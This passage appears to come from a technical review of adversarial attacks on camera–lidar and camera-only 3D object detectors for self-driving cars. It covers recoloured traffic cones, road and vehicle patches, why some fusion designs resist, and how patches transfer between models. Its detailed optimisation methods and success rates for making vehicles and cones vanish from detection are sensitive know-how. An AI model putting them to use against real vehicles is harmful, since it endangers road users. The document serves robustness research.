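One might also expect lidar to protect such a vehicle the most. Bai and colleagues found that a lidar-only version of TransFusion had an mAP of 70.4% for objects within 15 m and 35.3% for those beyond 30 m. Adding the camera raised mAP by 5.1 points at close range and 8.4 points at long range. Nearby objects thus depended least on the image, yet a patch on one of them still lowered its average score to 0.070.

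TransFusion's scoring formula implies that the patch mainly lowered the class probability. The score is the geometric mean of the heatmap value and the class probability, so a score of 0.07 means that their product is about 0.005. Suppose the lidar-only heatmap gives the vehicle a value of 0.8, and the patch reduces the heatmap that uses the image to zero. The average of the two is still 0.4, so the class probability must have fallen to about 0.012. TransFusion computes that probability after adding image features to the query, so the final score can fall far below the threshold even when the lidar data clearly mark the vehicle's position.

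## A recoloured traffic cone with ordinary lidar returns

Cui and colleagues recoloured nearly the whole surface of an object, whereas a patch on a vehicle is flat and covers only part of it. The object was a computer-generated traffic cone, which they inserted into nuScenes recordings with a method called AdvMTO. The full attack changes the cone's colours and shape, so it affects both sensors, but one stage changes only the colours and gives the detector the lidar returns of a normal cone. This stage lowered DeepInteraction's score for the cone by 95% and BEVFusion-MIT's by 17%, although BEVFusion-MIT had been the vulnerable one of the two in the road-patch test.

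The attack was white-box, with a separately optimised cone for each fusion detector and another for the camera-only BEVFormer.

### One cone for two sensors

Cui and colleagues built the cone from 100 computer-generated views, as a set of 15,819 small flat discs, each with a position, size, orientation, opacity and colour. Their program draws the discs as the front camera would see them and blends the result into the recorded picture. It doesn't alter the images from the other five cameras, which can't see a cone straight ahead.

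The same discs produce the lidar returns. The program renders a depth image from the lidar's position and looks up the depth d at which each simulated beam meets the cone. Depth runs along the forward axis of the view, so the distance along the beam itself is

ρ = d / cos θ + ε

where θ is the angle between the beam and the forward axis, and ε is a random error of about 2 cm. For a depth of 6.5 m and an angle of 10 degrees, the distance is 6.60 m. The program drops some returns at random and keeps at most 34 per sweep (one turn of the lidar). It also deletes recorded points that the cone would have blocked, and cone returns that a nearer object would have blocked.

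The cone must also appear in earlier sweeps. A single sweep is sparse, and *CoreNet* (2025) describes merging the previous nine into the current one as common practice on nuScenes. When Caesar and colleagues gave PointPillars ten sweeps instead of one, its mAP rose from 21.9% to 28.8%. In the cone tests, BEVFusion used nine earlier sweeps and DeepInteraction used ten, which is about half a second of driving. For camera input, both used only the current images.

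A car driving at 30 km/h covers 3.75 m in nine sweeps. A cone that is now 6.5 m ahead was therefore more than 10 m ahead in the oldest sweep, so fewer beams hit it then, and they hit it at different heights. Cui and colleagues fix the cone's position in world coordinates and recompute its returns from the lidar's position in each sweep. The detector's own software then converts all the points to the current coordinates and records each point's age.

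### The test placements

Cui and colleagues used 919 cone placements in 436 scenes, most of them to optimise the cones or choose between versions. The results come from 181 placements in 86 scenes reserved for testing. To select these, they took one moment from each of the 150 nuScenes validation scenes and placed the cone 6.5 m ahead, at three positions 25 cm apart. They kept the 181 of 450 placements in which all three detectors gave the unaltered cone a score of at least 0.3.

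The placements within a scene are nearly identical, so the number of scenes, 86, is the better estimate of the number of independent trials. These scenes still provide far more variety than Cheng and colleagues' tests, which used a single scene for each type of patch. One set of colours had to work in all 86 scenes.

### Changing only the colours

For the two fusion detectors, the search could change each disc's red, green and blue values by up to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, except on the cone's base. The limit was 0.08 for BEVFormer. Penalties discouraged colours unlike the cone's own, tints in its white band and abrupt changes between neighbouring discs. In the image, the average change was 0.05 to 0.06 for the fusion detectors and 0.02 for BEVFormer.

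The recoloured cone kept ordinary lidar returns because the simulation draws the strength of each return from the same distribution whatever the cone's colours. Real paint, however, could change how strongly a cone reflects laser pulses.

The table includes the later stages for comparison. An attack succeeds if it brings the cone's score below 0.3.

| Detector | What changed | Score, ordinary cone | Score, altered cone | Drop | Success rate |
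|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInteraction | Colours | 0.543 | 0.028 | 95% | 100% |
| DeepInteraction | Shape | 0.543 | 0.338 | 38% | 34% |
| DeepInteraction | Both | 0.543 | 0.017 | 97% | 100% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Colours | 0.443 | 0.368 | 17% | 23% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Shape | 0.443 | 0.243 | 45% | 60% |
| BEVFusion-MIT | Both | 0.443 | 0.180 | 59% | 81% |
| BEVFormer (camera only) | Colours | 0.793 | 0.103 | 87% | 85% |

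DeepInteraction lost the recoloured cone even more completely than BEVFormer, but the search against it used a wider colour limit. When both searches used a limit of 0.08, DeepInteraction's score fell by 76% and BEVFormer's by 87%. BEVFusion still detected the recoloured cone in about three-quarters of the placements, even though its score for the ordinary cone was closer to the threshold.

Unlike most of the patch studies, this one has a control for the pattern. Cui and colleagues also gave the cone random colours that changed its appearance as much as the optimised colours did, according to a standard measure of visual similarity. With the random colours, the average scores were 0.563 for DeepInteraction and 0.450 for BEVFusion, slightly higher than for the ordinary cone. The drops therefore come from the optimised colours rather than from the cone looking unusual.

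BEVFusion's resistance is harder to interpret. A tight limit on the colours doesn't seem to explain it, because raising the limit from 0.08 to 0.40 increased the drop only from 15% to 17%. For DeepInteraction, the same change increased it from 76% to 95%. But the search for DeepInteraction targeted the score of the proposal that became the cone's box, while the search for BEVFusion targeted the five highest traffic-cone values on the heatmap near the cone, which are computed earlier and only partly determine the final score. The searches also ran for only 20 updates, and the last update gave the best result for every detector, so a longer search might have lowered the scores further.

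The contrast between the two detectors remained when Cui and colleagues rebuilt the cone from 3D blobs instead of flat discs. Recolouring then lowered the score by 92% in DeepInteraction and 15% in BEVFusion.

The score can be low even when the detector finds the cone, because only boxes labelled as traffic cones count. A box in the right place with the label "barrier" would leave the score at zero. Some of the missed cones may have been misclassified in this way, and a driving system might still brake for them. Cui and colleagues don't report how many were misclassified.

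Because the colours go all the way round the cone, the camera sees a different part of the pattern when the cone turns. In a separate test on DeepInteraction, cones optimised at three headings scored about 0.03 on average when turned 45 degrees to either side, while cones optimised at a single heading scored 0.37 higher. The attacker therefore has to optimise the colours for different headings as well as cover the whole surface.

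### What changing the shape adds

Cui and colleagues chose the cone's shape from just 12 preset deformations, each of which moved part of the surface by up to 10 cm. Even with this crude search, adding the new shape to the new colours raised the attack's success rate against BEVFusion from 23% to 81%. On DeepInteraction, the colours alone had already hidden every cone.

Changing the cone's shape affects both its image and its lidar returns. To separate the two effects, Cui and colleagues gave each detector the image of the fully altered cone with the lidar returns of the ordinary one, and then the reverse.

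| Altered input | DeepInteraction: score | DeepInteraction: cones hidden | BEVFusion-MIT: score | BEVFusion-MIT: cones hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.049 | 181 of 181 | 0.372 | 44 of 180 |
| Lidar only | 0.366 | 51 of 181 | 0.241 | 116 of 180 |
| Both | 0.017 | 181 of 181 | 0.180 | 148 of 180 |

In the image-only condition, the camera records a recoloured and reshaped cone where the lidar measures a normal one. On BEVFusion, this did no more damage than recolouring alone (0.372 against 0.368), so nearly all the added effect of the new shape must have come through the lidar returns. No physical object could produce this mismatch, but the condition confirms that the image influenced DeepInteraction's score much more than BEVFusion's.

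### Leaving out the earlier sweeps

Cui and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on simulating the cone in earlier lidar sweeps. They gave BEVFusion the ordinary cone and a recoloured, reshaped one. They either added the cone's lidar returns to the current sweep only, copied those returns into the earlier sweeps, or computed the returns separately for each sweep.

| Cone's lidar returns | Score, ordinary cone | Score, altered cone | Difference | Success rate |
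|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current sweep only | 0.327 | 0.191 | 0.136 | 78% |
| Copied into earlier sweeps | 0.395 | 0.246 | 0.149 | 59% |
| Computed for each sweep | 0.443 | 0.180 | 0.263 | 82% |

Without the earlier sweeps, BEVFusion barely recognised even the ordinary cone, which scored 0.327 on average. The altered cone's score hardly changed, so the measured effect of the attack was only about half as large. Cui and colleagues used the same 181 placements throughout, which they had chosen with the cone present in every sweep. Given the ordinary cone's low average, many placements probably scored below 0.3 before any attack, but the 78% success rate still includes them as successes.

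They ran this comparison only with the new shape included, so it doesn't show how missing sweeps would affect the colour-only result. With fewer lidar points on the cone, the image might have more influence. Patches on real vehicles avoid this problem because the recorded sweeps already include the vehicles' returns.

BEVFormer similarly depends on past images. When the current image showed the recoloured cone, its score was 0.103 if the earlier images also showed the recoloured cone, and 0.239 if they showed the ordinary one.

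### The earlier mesh attack

An older attack on cones, MSF-ADV, changes only their shape. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, wanted one object that would mislead both sensors at once. They represented the cone as a mesh, a surface of connected corner points, and moved the points by up to 2 cm in each direction. They kept the original colours because strange colours would look suspicious and be hard to print accurately.

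They attacked the Apollo and Autoware driving systems, which use decision-level fusion. They counted an attack as successful only when both the camera and lidar detectors missed the cone, which happened in all 100 of their KITTI scenes.

Cui and colleagues adapted MSF-ADV to their own, harder task, in which one mesh per detector had to work in every scene. They let each point move up to 20 cm in each direction. The adapted attack succeeded in 73% of placements on DeepInteraction and 42% on BEVFormer, but only 3% on BEVFusion, whose average score fell from 0.473 to 0.472. Recolouring alone succeeded more often on all three detectors.

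The 3% is weak evidence that BEVFusion resists changes in shape, since one of the 12 preset deformations hid the cone from it in 60% of placements with much less movement. The adapted search probably failed to find a good shape. On DeepInteraction, by contrast, the mesh attack did better than the preset deformations (73% against 34%). These figures therefore reflect the particular searches used more than the relative effects of colour and shape.

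### From cones to cars

Relying on the image helps a detector more with cones than with cars. Caesar and colleagues describe cones as easy to see in images but easy to overlook in a point cloud. The camera-only MonoDIS had an average precision of 48.7% on cones, against 30.8% for the lidar-only PointPillars, but PointPillars was well ahead on cars. Yang and colleagues found that DeepInteraction scored 80.0% on cones, against 74.1% for a lidar-only detector, while the gain on cars was smaller, from 86.5% to 88.5%.

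Average object sizes and point densities in *Real-Aug* (2023) imply that, over ten sweeps, a nuScenes cone returns about 86 lidar points and a car about 900. The simulated cone could return more than the average cone, up to 34 points per sweep or 340 over ten, because it was close to the lidar. A car at the same distance would still return many more.

This suggests that recolouring should hide a cone more easily than a car. But DeepInteraction's result is consistent with the 83% drop in its score when the patch was on a large, close vehicle. Its weakness to changes on the object itself is therefore not limited to small objects with few lidar points.

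Contrary to the expected pattern, BEVFusion-MIT's score fell by 69% for the patched vehicle but only 17% for the recoloured cone, even though the cone gave it less lidar evidence. The vehicle test was easier for the attacker in other ways. The patch could take any colours, and it had to work on only one vehicle in one drive. It also covered more of the image, since a 1 × 1 m patch at 8 m fills about 20,000 pixels of the full-size front image, while a cone of average size 6.5 m ahead fills about 7,000. Cui and colleagues didn't recolour a vehicle under the conditions of their cone test, so their results can't separate the effect of the object itself from the effects of these differences.

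## Why some fusion designs resisted

BEVFusion-MIT was vulnerable to the road patch and DeepInteraction was not, but DeepInteraction was the more vulnerable of the two to the recoloured traffic cone. An explanation of why a design resisted therefore has to specify the attack. Resistance may depend on where a detector's proposals come from, which image backbone it uses, or how much accuracy it gains from images.

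### Where the proposals come from

Zhu and colleagues attribute BEVFusion's larger losses to how it generates proposals. It takes them from a map that already mixes image and lidar features, whereas TransFusion, they say, uses only lidar features at this stage. Cheng and colleagues write instead that TransFusion's queries consist of lidar features but that it uses fused features to select them. If they are right, a patch could keep TransFusion from proposing an object at all.

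The TransFusion paper supports the second description for the full model. Bai and colleagues first trained the lidar part alone for 20 epochs, and at that stage only lidar determined the queries. They then trained the image parts for six more epochs, including the second heatmap, through which the image also affects query selection. The first description fits a version they tested without this heatmap. In a shortened training run, that version had an mAP of 64.8%, against 65.6% for the full model.

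Cheng and colleagues used the best-performing version of each detector, which suggests they used the full model. Zhu and colleagues don't say which version they used. Its mAP on unaltered images was 67.2%, close to the 67.5% published for the full model, but the two versions' scores are too similar to identify it.

Even in the full model, an object that a patch erases from the second heatmap will often keep its query, because the lidar-only heatmap still contributes to query selection. TransFusion selects 200 queries, more than the 142 objects in the most crowded nuScenes frame. When Bai and colleagues cut the number of queries to 100, mAP fell only from 65.6% to 64.2%. Lidar therefore dominates TransFusion's proposals but does not fully determine them.

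The road-patch results only partly fit this explanation. Of the four fusion detectors that the patch did not harm, TransFusion and DeepInteraction select their queries in this way. But UVTR starts from learned queries that are the same for every scene, according to Cheng and colleagues, and PointAugmenting attaches image features to the lidar points before proposing objects. So a detector can evidently resist a road patch without lidar-led proposals.

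Such proposals also gave TransFusion and DeepInteraction little protection when the patch was on the vehicle, because both use the image again afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues also added faint noise to each sensor's data separately. BEVFusion lost more accuracy than TransFusion when the noise was in the images, and less when it was in the point cloud. This is good evidence that BEVFusion relies more on images than TransFusion does, but proposals may not be the reason, because the two models differ in many other ways.

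Detectors that combine cameras with radar often reverse TransFusion's design by starting from the camera. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that such detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image and then discard radar points that match no proposal. They tested two camera-radar detectors, RADIANT and CRN. Radar depth errors of 200% lowered mAP by 4% in RADIANT and 8% in CRN, while strong blur in the front camera's images lowered it by about 25% in both.

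The effect on objects in front of the car was probably greater than 25%. RADIANT's mAP levelled off at about 0.27 under seven of the eight camera attacks, which is consistent with losing most objects ahead while the other five cameras still worked. But the strength of a depth error can't be directly compared with that of a blur, and radar points in nuScenes are so sparse that corrupting them might do little harm in any design. The study also used only blur and lens distortion, not optimised patches.

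### The image backbone

Cheng and colleagues suspect that the image backbone determines which type of sensitivity a model has. All five object-sensitive models use convolutional image networks, mostly versions of ResNet. The two globally sensitive models, BEVFusion-MIT and BEVFusion-PKU, use Swin Transformers.

A convolutional network combines each pixel with its immediate neighbours, usually in 3 × 3 blocks. Swin uses self-attention, which lets every cell in a window draw on every other cell in it. In the standard small Swin, a window is 7 × 7 cells, and the cells grow from 4 pixels wide in the first stage to 32 in the last. The last windows are 224 pixels wide, in images that BEVFusion-MIT has reduced to 256 × 704, so a pedestrian and a patch on the road below can easily fall in the same window. ResNet50's many layers together also cover several hundred pixels, but distant pixels usually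 have much less weight.

To test the idea, Cheng and colleagues retrained BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet50 and drew a new sensitivity map. The bright areas were more concentrated on objects than before, which favours their explanation. This is the only experiment that changed a fusion detector's backbone while keeping its fusion design. The maps correctly separated the original models that the road patch harmed from those it didn't, but the paper reports no patch attack on the retrained model, so it is unknown whether the patch would fail on it.

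UVTR gives some further support for the role of the backbone. Like BEVFusion, it places image features from the whole scene in a shared 3D space, but it has a ResNet backbone, and the road patch did not harm it. However, UVTR also keeps the height dimension, which may stop features of the road surface from mixing with those of objects on the road.

Cheng and colleagues recommend ResNet50 as the safer choice. Using it would lower accuracy only slightly. In shortened training runs, Liu and colleagues measured an mAP of 65.3% for BEVFusion-MIT with ResNet50 and 66.4% with Swin.

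The image backbone may also have influenced Zhu and colleagues' comparison of TransFusion and BEVFusion. They don't name the backbones of their fusion models, but their BEVFusion has an mAP of 68.5% and an NDS of 71.4% on unaltered data, matching the published scores of the Swin version. They list 37 million parameters for TransFusion. The standard version, which uses a convolutional backbone called DLA34, has only 27.8 million, but Bai and colleagues also tried ResNet50, which would bring the total to about 36 million. The two models therefore probably differed in their image backbones, Swin and ResNet, as well as in how they make proposals.

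The two models also differed in training, since Liu and colleagues trained BEVFusion's image backbone with the rest of the network, while Bai and colleagues kept TransFusion's fixed. TransFusion's standard images also have twice as many pixels as BEVFusion-MIT's, and resolution can affect scores under attack. When Zhu and colleagues doubled the width and height of the images for the camera-only BEVDet, its NDS under 5% scene-constant patches rose from 12.7 to 18.9. But low resolution can't explain the road-patch results, because BEVFusion-PKU lost the most there and its standard images are as large as TransFusion's.

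One comparison did hold the backbone constant, but it used two camera-only detectors, DETR3D and BEVFormer, both with ResNet101. Zhu and colleagues added faint noise to 200 samples and found that it changed the image features by nearly the same amount in both detectors (4.75 and 4.80 on a normalised error scale), so any difference in robustness must arise after the backbone. In BEVFormer, the noise caused activity in empty parts of the bird's-eye-view map, which led to many false detections.

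Under the same noise, mAP was similar for DETR3D (1.8%) and BEVFormer (1.6%), although NDS differed more, at 15.9 and 11.7. This only weakly suggests that a map covering the whole scene gives an attacker more to corrupt, whichever backbone supplies the features.

### How much accuracy the images add

A detector that gains a lot from images might also lose a lot when someone corrupts them. Cheng and colleagues collected published mAP figures for versions of five detectors trained on one sensor or both. The table shows these figures alongside the gain over lidar alone and the losses from the two patch tests.

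| Detector | Camera only | Lidar only | Both | Gain from images | mAP lost to road patch | Score lost to patch on vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.333 | 0.576 | 0.664 | 0.088 | 38% | 69% |
| UVTR | 0.362 | 0.609 | 0.654 | 0.045 | None | 79% |
| TransFusion | – | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.034 | None | 89% |
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.227 | 0.649 | 0.679 | 0.030 | 57% | 76% |
| DeepInteraction | – | 0.692 | 0.699 | 0.007 | None | 83% |

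How much a model gained from images doesn't predict how much it lost with the patch on the road or on the vehicle. BEVFusion-PKU and TransFusion gained almost the same amount, yet the road patch removed more than half of BEVFusion-PKU's mAP and none of TransFusion's. With the patch on the vehicle, BEVFusion-MIT lost the least even though it had gained the most from images, while DeepInteraction, which had gained almost nothing, lost 83% of its score.

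The gains aren't fully comparable because they come from different training schedules and test data. TransFusion gains 0.034 on the nuScenes test set, 0.024 on the validation set and 0.056 after shortened training. BEVFusion-MIT's gain of 0.088 also comes from shortened training, so it is fairer to compare it with TransFusion's 0.056. That comparison narrows the gap, but BEVFusion-MIT still gains more.

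The gain should also be a poor guide because it compares a network that learned to use images with one that learned to work without them, whereas an attack gives bad images to a network that learned to use them. Bai and colleagues measured both the gain and the effect of bad image input for three fusion methods built on the same lidar detector, which had an mAP of 60.0% alone. The methods were TransFusion's own, point-by-point joining of image features to lidar features, and the one used in PointAugmenting. They then set the features of all six images to zero.

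| Fusion method | mAP with images | Gain over lidar alone | mAP with blank image features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-by-point joining | 63.3 | 3.3 | 39.5 | 23.8 |
| PointAugmenting's method | 64.2 | 4.2 | 47.0 | 17.2 |
| TransFusion's method | 65.6 | 5.6 | 61.7 | 3.9 |

The fusion method whose performance improved most when images were added also had the smallest drop without them. All the methods used the same lidar detector, so the way a network combines its features affects how much it depends on the image.

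A detector can depend heavily on images and still resist a patch in one place. PointAugmenting's score fell by 17.2 points without images, but the road patch barely affected the detector. Blank images remove useful features from every lidar point, whereas a patch on the road mainly changes the features of points on or near it.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Comparing more published detectors won't show why some fusion designs resisted, because the detectors differ in many ways at once. *Unity is Strength?* (2024) examines how fusion architecture affects robustness, benchmarking seven fusion detectors and five single-sensor ones under five types of lidar attack and six types of camera attack. But it represents physical attacks on the sensors as corruptions of their data, which is a different threat from a patch optimised against a particular network.

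A more decisive experiment would build four versions of BEVFusion-MIT. Two would have Swin and two ResNet50. In each pair, one would select its queries from the fused map and the other from the lidar map alone, with the later layers still reading the fused map. Image size, training data and lidar backbone would stay the same. The researchers would compute a new road patch for each version and test it at many junctions. The explanations predict different results:

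| Backbone | Source of queries | Damage if the backbone decides | Damage if the proposals decide | Damage if it takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Fused map | Large | Large | Large |
| Swin | Lidar map | Large | Small | Small |
| ResNet50 | Fused map | Small | Large | Small |
| ResNet50 | Lidar map | Small | Small | Small |

Retraining each version without images would also show whether patches do more damage to the versions that benefit more from images. Each patch would need several independent searches, since one unlucky search could make a vulnerable model look robust. Repeating the experiment with patches on vehicles would show whether the same design choice matters there.

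A much easier first step would be to test the road patch on the ResNet50 version that Cheng and colleagues have already trained. If the patch were as effective there as on the Swin version, that would be strong evidence against the backbone explanation.

### Combining two finished lists of objects

With decision-level fusion, a patch can corrupt only the camera detector's output, so the weight of that output matters. Suppose the system computes

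combined score = w × camera score + (1 − w) × lidar score

and ignores objects below 0.3. A car scores 0.9 from the camera and 0.8 from the lidar, and a patch lowers the camera score to 0.05. If w is 0.3, the combined score is 0.575 and the car remains. If w is 0.7, the combined score is 0.275 and the car disappears.

A low camera weight makes the system vulnerable to attacks on the lidar. Suppose false laser returns produce a fake car that scores 0.8 from the lidar and 0 from the camera. With a camera weight w of 0.3, the combined score is 0.56 and the system accepts the car. With w at 0.7, the score is 0.24 and the system rejects it. Cheng and colleagues suggest that earlier lidar-only attacks succeeded against Baidu's Apollo because it gives the lidar results more weight. Relying on lidar is risky even without an attacker. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Robustness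 of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, found that most fusion methods fail when something disrupts the lidar input.

Experiments on 2D detection don't suggest that combining the sensors later is generally safer. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found early fusion more robust than late fusion in networks without adversarial training, and about equally robust with it. Those results may not carry over to decision-level fusion of two complete 3D detectors. Cheng and colleagues tested only data-level and feature-level fusion, and the cone attack on Apollo and Autoware changed the object's shape for both sensors. It is plausible that decision-level fusion protects against a camera-only patch, but these experiments didn't measure that.

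### When the sensors disagree

A system could also compare the sensors while driving and reduce the influence of one that seems unreliable. Zhou and colleagues outline such a scheme for cameras and radar but haven't tested it. One of its measures divides the difference between the two sensors' depth estimates by the sum of the estimates' uncertainties. For a camera estimate of 20 ± 2 m and a radar estimate of 12 ± 0.5 m, the result is 8/2.5, or 3.2. A high value shows that the sensors disagree, but not which one is wrong.

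The uncertainties don't show which sensor to trust either, because a network can be highly confident about an attacked image. Zhou and colleagues therefore suggest predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the car's own motion, then treating the sensor that differs more from the prediction as more suspect. This should work well when a camera fails suddenly, but less well if a patch has been in view since the object first appeared, because the earlier frames would contain the same error.

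A depth comparison may also miss a patch that makes an object vanish, since there may be no camera-based depth left to compare. The check would have to compare detected objects instead. TransFusion already produces most of the data needed for this. Its first decoder layer outputs boxes and classes based mainly on lidar, and Bai and colleagues use these as the final output for objects outside the cameras' view. Software could compare the first layer's boxes with the second layer's and raise an alarm when a confident detection from the first is missing from the second.

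But the second layer exists to correct the first, so the image will be right in many disagreements. On the nuScenes test set, the lidar-only version of TransFusion reaches an average precision of 86.2% for cars, and the full model reaches 87.1%. The full model's advantage is larger for traffic cones (4.7 points) and bicycles (8.7 points). These differences suggest that a rule favouring lidar in every conflict would lower average precision only slightly for cars but much more for bicycles and cones. Bicycles and cones also return few laser pulses, so the lidar may miss one that a patch has hidden from the camera, leaving no disagreement to detect.

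## Whether a patch works on a model it was not made for

Nearly all the attacks on fusion detectors described so far were white-box. Cheng and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the target model, perhaps by reverse-engineering a car's software, using an open-source system or getting a leak from an insider. They suggest that manufacturers could protect their models better. That would help much less if an attacker could compute a patch on a public model that also worked on the protected one. No study published by the start of December 2026 appears to have tested a patch made for one camera–lidar fusion detector on another. The nearest evidence comes from tests that changed something other than the model, used faint noise instead of a patch, or attacked detectors without lidar.

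### Four kinds of transfer

Researchers may test a pattern on different frames, a different scene, a different dataset with its own sensors, or a different model from the one used to compute it. Only testing on a different model shows whether an attacker could do without the target's weights. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, using a camouflage that covers a whole car, but all their target models were camera-only.

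| Experiment | What changed before the test | Did the detectors use lidar? |
|---|---|---|
| Road and vehicle patches in nuScenes (Cheng and colleagues) | Frames of the same scene | Six of seven |
| Vehicle patch in the simulator (Cheng and colleagues) | Scene | Yes |
| Recoloured cone (Cui and colleagues) | Scene | Two of three |
| Rooftop object (Tu and colleagues) | Dataset and sensors | Yes |
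| Faint noise over the whole image (Zhu and colleagues) | Model | Two of seven |
| Object beside a vehicle (*SABER*) | Scene and, in a separate test, model | No |
| Whole-car camouflage (Lyu and colleagues) | Model | No |

Patterns can keep working in new scenes if they are optimised on scenes that are varied enough. *SABER* optimised an object on 28,130 nuScenes training frames and tested it on 6,019 validation frames. The camera-only detector BEVDet had an mAP of 27.5% with a plain grey cylinder beside each vehicle and 16.0% with the optimised object in the same places.

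How well a pattern works from new viewpoints depends on the detector. Cui and colleagues optimised cones at several headings and then moved them. DeepInteraction's average score for the cone optimised against it stayed at about 0.05 or lower from 5 to 10 m. BEVFormer's score for its cone rose from 0.07 at 6.5 m, the distance used in the optimisation, to 0.60 at 10 m.

### A new dataset with different sensors

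Tu and colleagues transferred their rooftop objects between KITTI and XENITH, using MMF as the detector on both datasets. They call the test black-box, which suggests that MMF had different weights on each dataset, but they did not test a detector with a different design.

| Object optimised on | Tested on | Car hidden | False detection | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENITH | XENITH | 43.15% | 11.77% | 49.76% |
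| XENITH | KITTI | 12.64% | 6.12% | 18.22% |
| KITTI | KITTI | 32.76% | 4.38% | 34.68% |
| KITTI | XENITH | 14.20% | 2.86% | 16.88% |

The object optimised for XENITH had a success rate of 49.76% on XENITH and 18.22% on KITTI, while the object optimised for KITTI fell from 34.68% on KITTI to 16.88% on XENITH. Part of each difference may come from one dataset being easier to attack, which comparing objects on the same dataset avoids. On KITTI, a random object succeeded 7.64% of the time, so the XENITH object had about 39% of the KITTI object's advantage over a random one. On XENITH, the KITTI object had only 19% of the XENITH object's advantage.

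False detections are an exception to the pattern. On KITTI, the object from XENITH caused more of them (6.12%) than the object optimised on KITTI (4.38%). Both rates are low, and Tu and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They think that differences in image resolution and hardware probably weakened the transfer. The test can't confirm this, because the scenes, the sensors and probably the weights all changed at once. The object also appeared in the lidar data, so some of the remaining effect may have come from its shape. In a similar camera-only test, Xie and colleagues moved a patch from nuScenes to KITTI, where a random pattern alone caused more than half of the drop in accuracy.

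### Why a change of model weakens a pattern

The same change to a pixel can lower one model's score for a car and raise another's. Suppose that making one pixel of a patch redder lowers the score by 0.03 in both model A and model B, while making a second pixel redder lowers A's score by 0.02 but raises B's by 0.02. An attacker with A's weights makes both pixels redder, which lowers A's score by 0.05 but B's by only 0.01. An attacker with B's weights would make the first pixel redder and the second less red, which would lower B's score by 0.05, five times as much as the patch made for A does.

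Models with similar designs and training data are more likely to react to pixels in the same way. Zhu and colleagues tested attacks that used noise too faint for a person to notice, and found that they transferred better between models with similar architectures. It made little difference whether the models used a bird's-eye-view map. They published the results as a chart without a table of values, and their written conclusion doesn't single out TransFusion or BEVFusion.

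Results for noise may not apply to patches. Noise can change every pixel a little, and much of its effect may come from fine details that matter only to one network. A patch changes fewer pixels by much larger amounts. It also has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, which favours coarser patterns that might affect several networks in similar ways. But a patch on the road affects a distant object only if the target network spreads image features that far. The noise test doesn't show which of these effects is stronger.

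An attacker can also optimise a patch on several models at once. In the example above, the second pixel's effects on A and B cancel out, so a joint search would mainly use the first pixel, which works on both. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that patches optimised jointly on two detectors substantially degraded other detectors and worked on other datasets. The paper appears to concern ordinary image detectors, so it supports joint optimisation but doesn't estimate how well patches transfer between camera–lidar detectors.

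### Hiding objects, moving them and inventing them

Tests on camera-only 3D detectors suggest that transfer also depends on the attacker's goal. The object from *SABER*, which makes detectors worse at finding a nearby vehicle, transferred well between BEVDet and the closely related BEVDet4D, but less well from those two to BEVFormer. This matches the finding for noise.

The patterns that Ju and colleagues designed to shift a vehicle's detected position mostly failed on other models. In the third frame, a pattern made for BEVDet moved BEVDet's box by 0.68 m, but BEVDepth's by only 0.01 m and FastBEV++'s by 0.05 m. The largest shift on another model in that frame was 0.13 m, when a pattern made for BEVDepth was tested on FastBEV++. The BEVDet pattern had little effect on BEVDepth even though both models use estimated depth to place image features on the map. Shifting a box steadily in one direction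 requires finer control than lowering a score, which may explain why the patterns transferred poorly. They still worked on other types of vehicle after Ju and colleagues adapted them to the new bodies.

Wang and colleagues create false vehicles with road posters, and one step of their method uses the target model's responses to adjust each poster to its scene. Without access to the target model, they had to skip this step. They generated 500 posters with a generator trained on a source model and kept the ten that produced the highest confidence. Skipping the adjustment makes the posters much less successful, even against the source model.

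### A camouflage designed to transfer

Lyu and colleagues tried to improve transfer by attacking the bird's-eye-view map instead of the detection scores. Their method, BEVCA, optimises the paintwork of an Audi E-Tron in the CARLA simulator. Each simulated scene exists in two versions, one with the camouflaged car and one without any car. The search minimises

L = mean |B_car − B_empty| + 1000 × L_smooth

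B_car and B_empty are BEVFormer's map features for the two versions, and L_smooth penalises abrupt colour changes between neighbouring pixels. If the first term reached zero, the map would look as though the car weren't there. The mean covers only map cells within 15 m of the car's distance and 15 degrees of its direction. The car affects only about 3% of the map, and when Lyu and colleagues averaged over the whole map instead, the camouflage had almost no effect.

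The camouflage was optimised on BEVFormer-base and tested on four other versions of BEVFormer. It was also tested on three mapping models, which mark the area occupied by vehicles on a map but don't draw boxes. The table gives average precision for the BEVFormer models and IoU for the mapping models. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Model | Ordinary paint | AdvPatch | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
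| BEVFormer-base (white-box) | 0.618 | 0.601 | 0.567 | 0.191 |
| BEVFormer-small | 0.721 | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.285 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | 0.514 | 0.516 | 0.404 | 0.381 |
| BEVFormer-base-seg-det | 0.750 | 0.703 | 0.634 | 0.329 |
| BEVFormer-small-seg-det | 0.634 | 0.608 | 0.523 | 0.331 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot (mapping) | 0.509 | 0.479 | 0.306 | 0.253 |
| Cross View Transformer (mapping) | 0.609 | 0.579 | 0.401 | 0.307 |
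| SinBEVT (mapping) | 0.570 | 0.533 | 0.360 | 0.273 |

The CNCA column helps separate transfer from the general effect of an unusual-looking car. CNCA is an earlier camouflage that the same team made against ordinary 2D vehicle detectors, so it was not optimised on BEVFormer. On three of the four black-box BEVFormer versions, CNCA caused only 22 to 37% of the drop that BEVCA caused. On BEVFormer-tiny it caused 83%, and on the three mapping models 69 to 79%. Optimising on BEVFormer-base therefore helped a great deal against most of the other BEVFormer versions but added much less against other designs. A random camouflage would have been a better control, because CNCA is itself adversarial.

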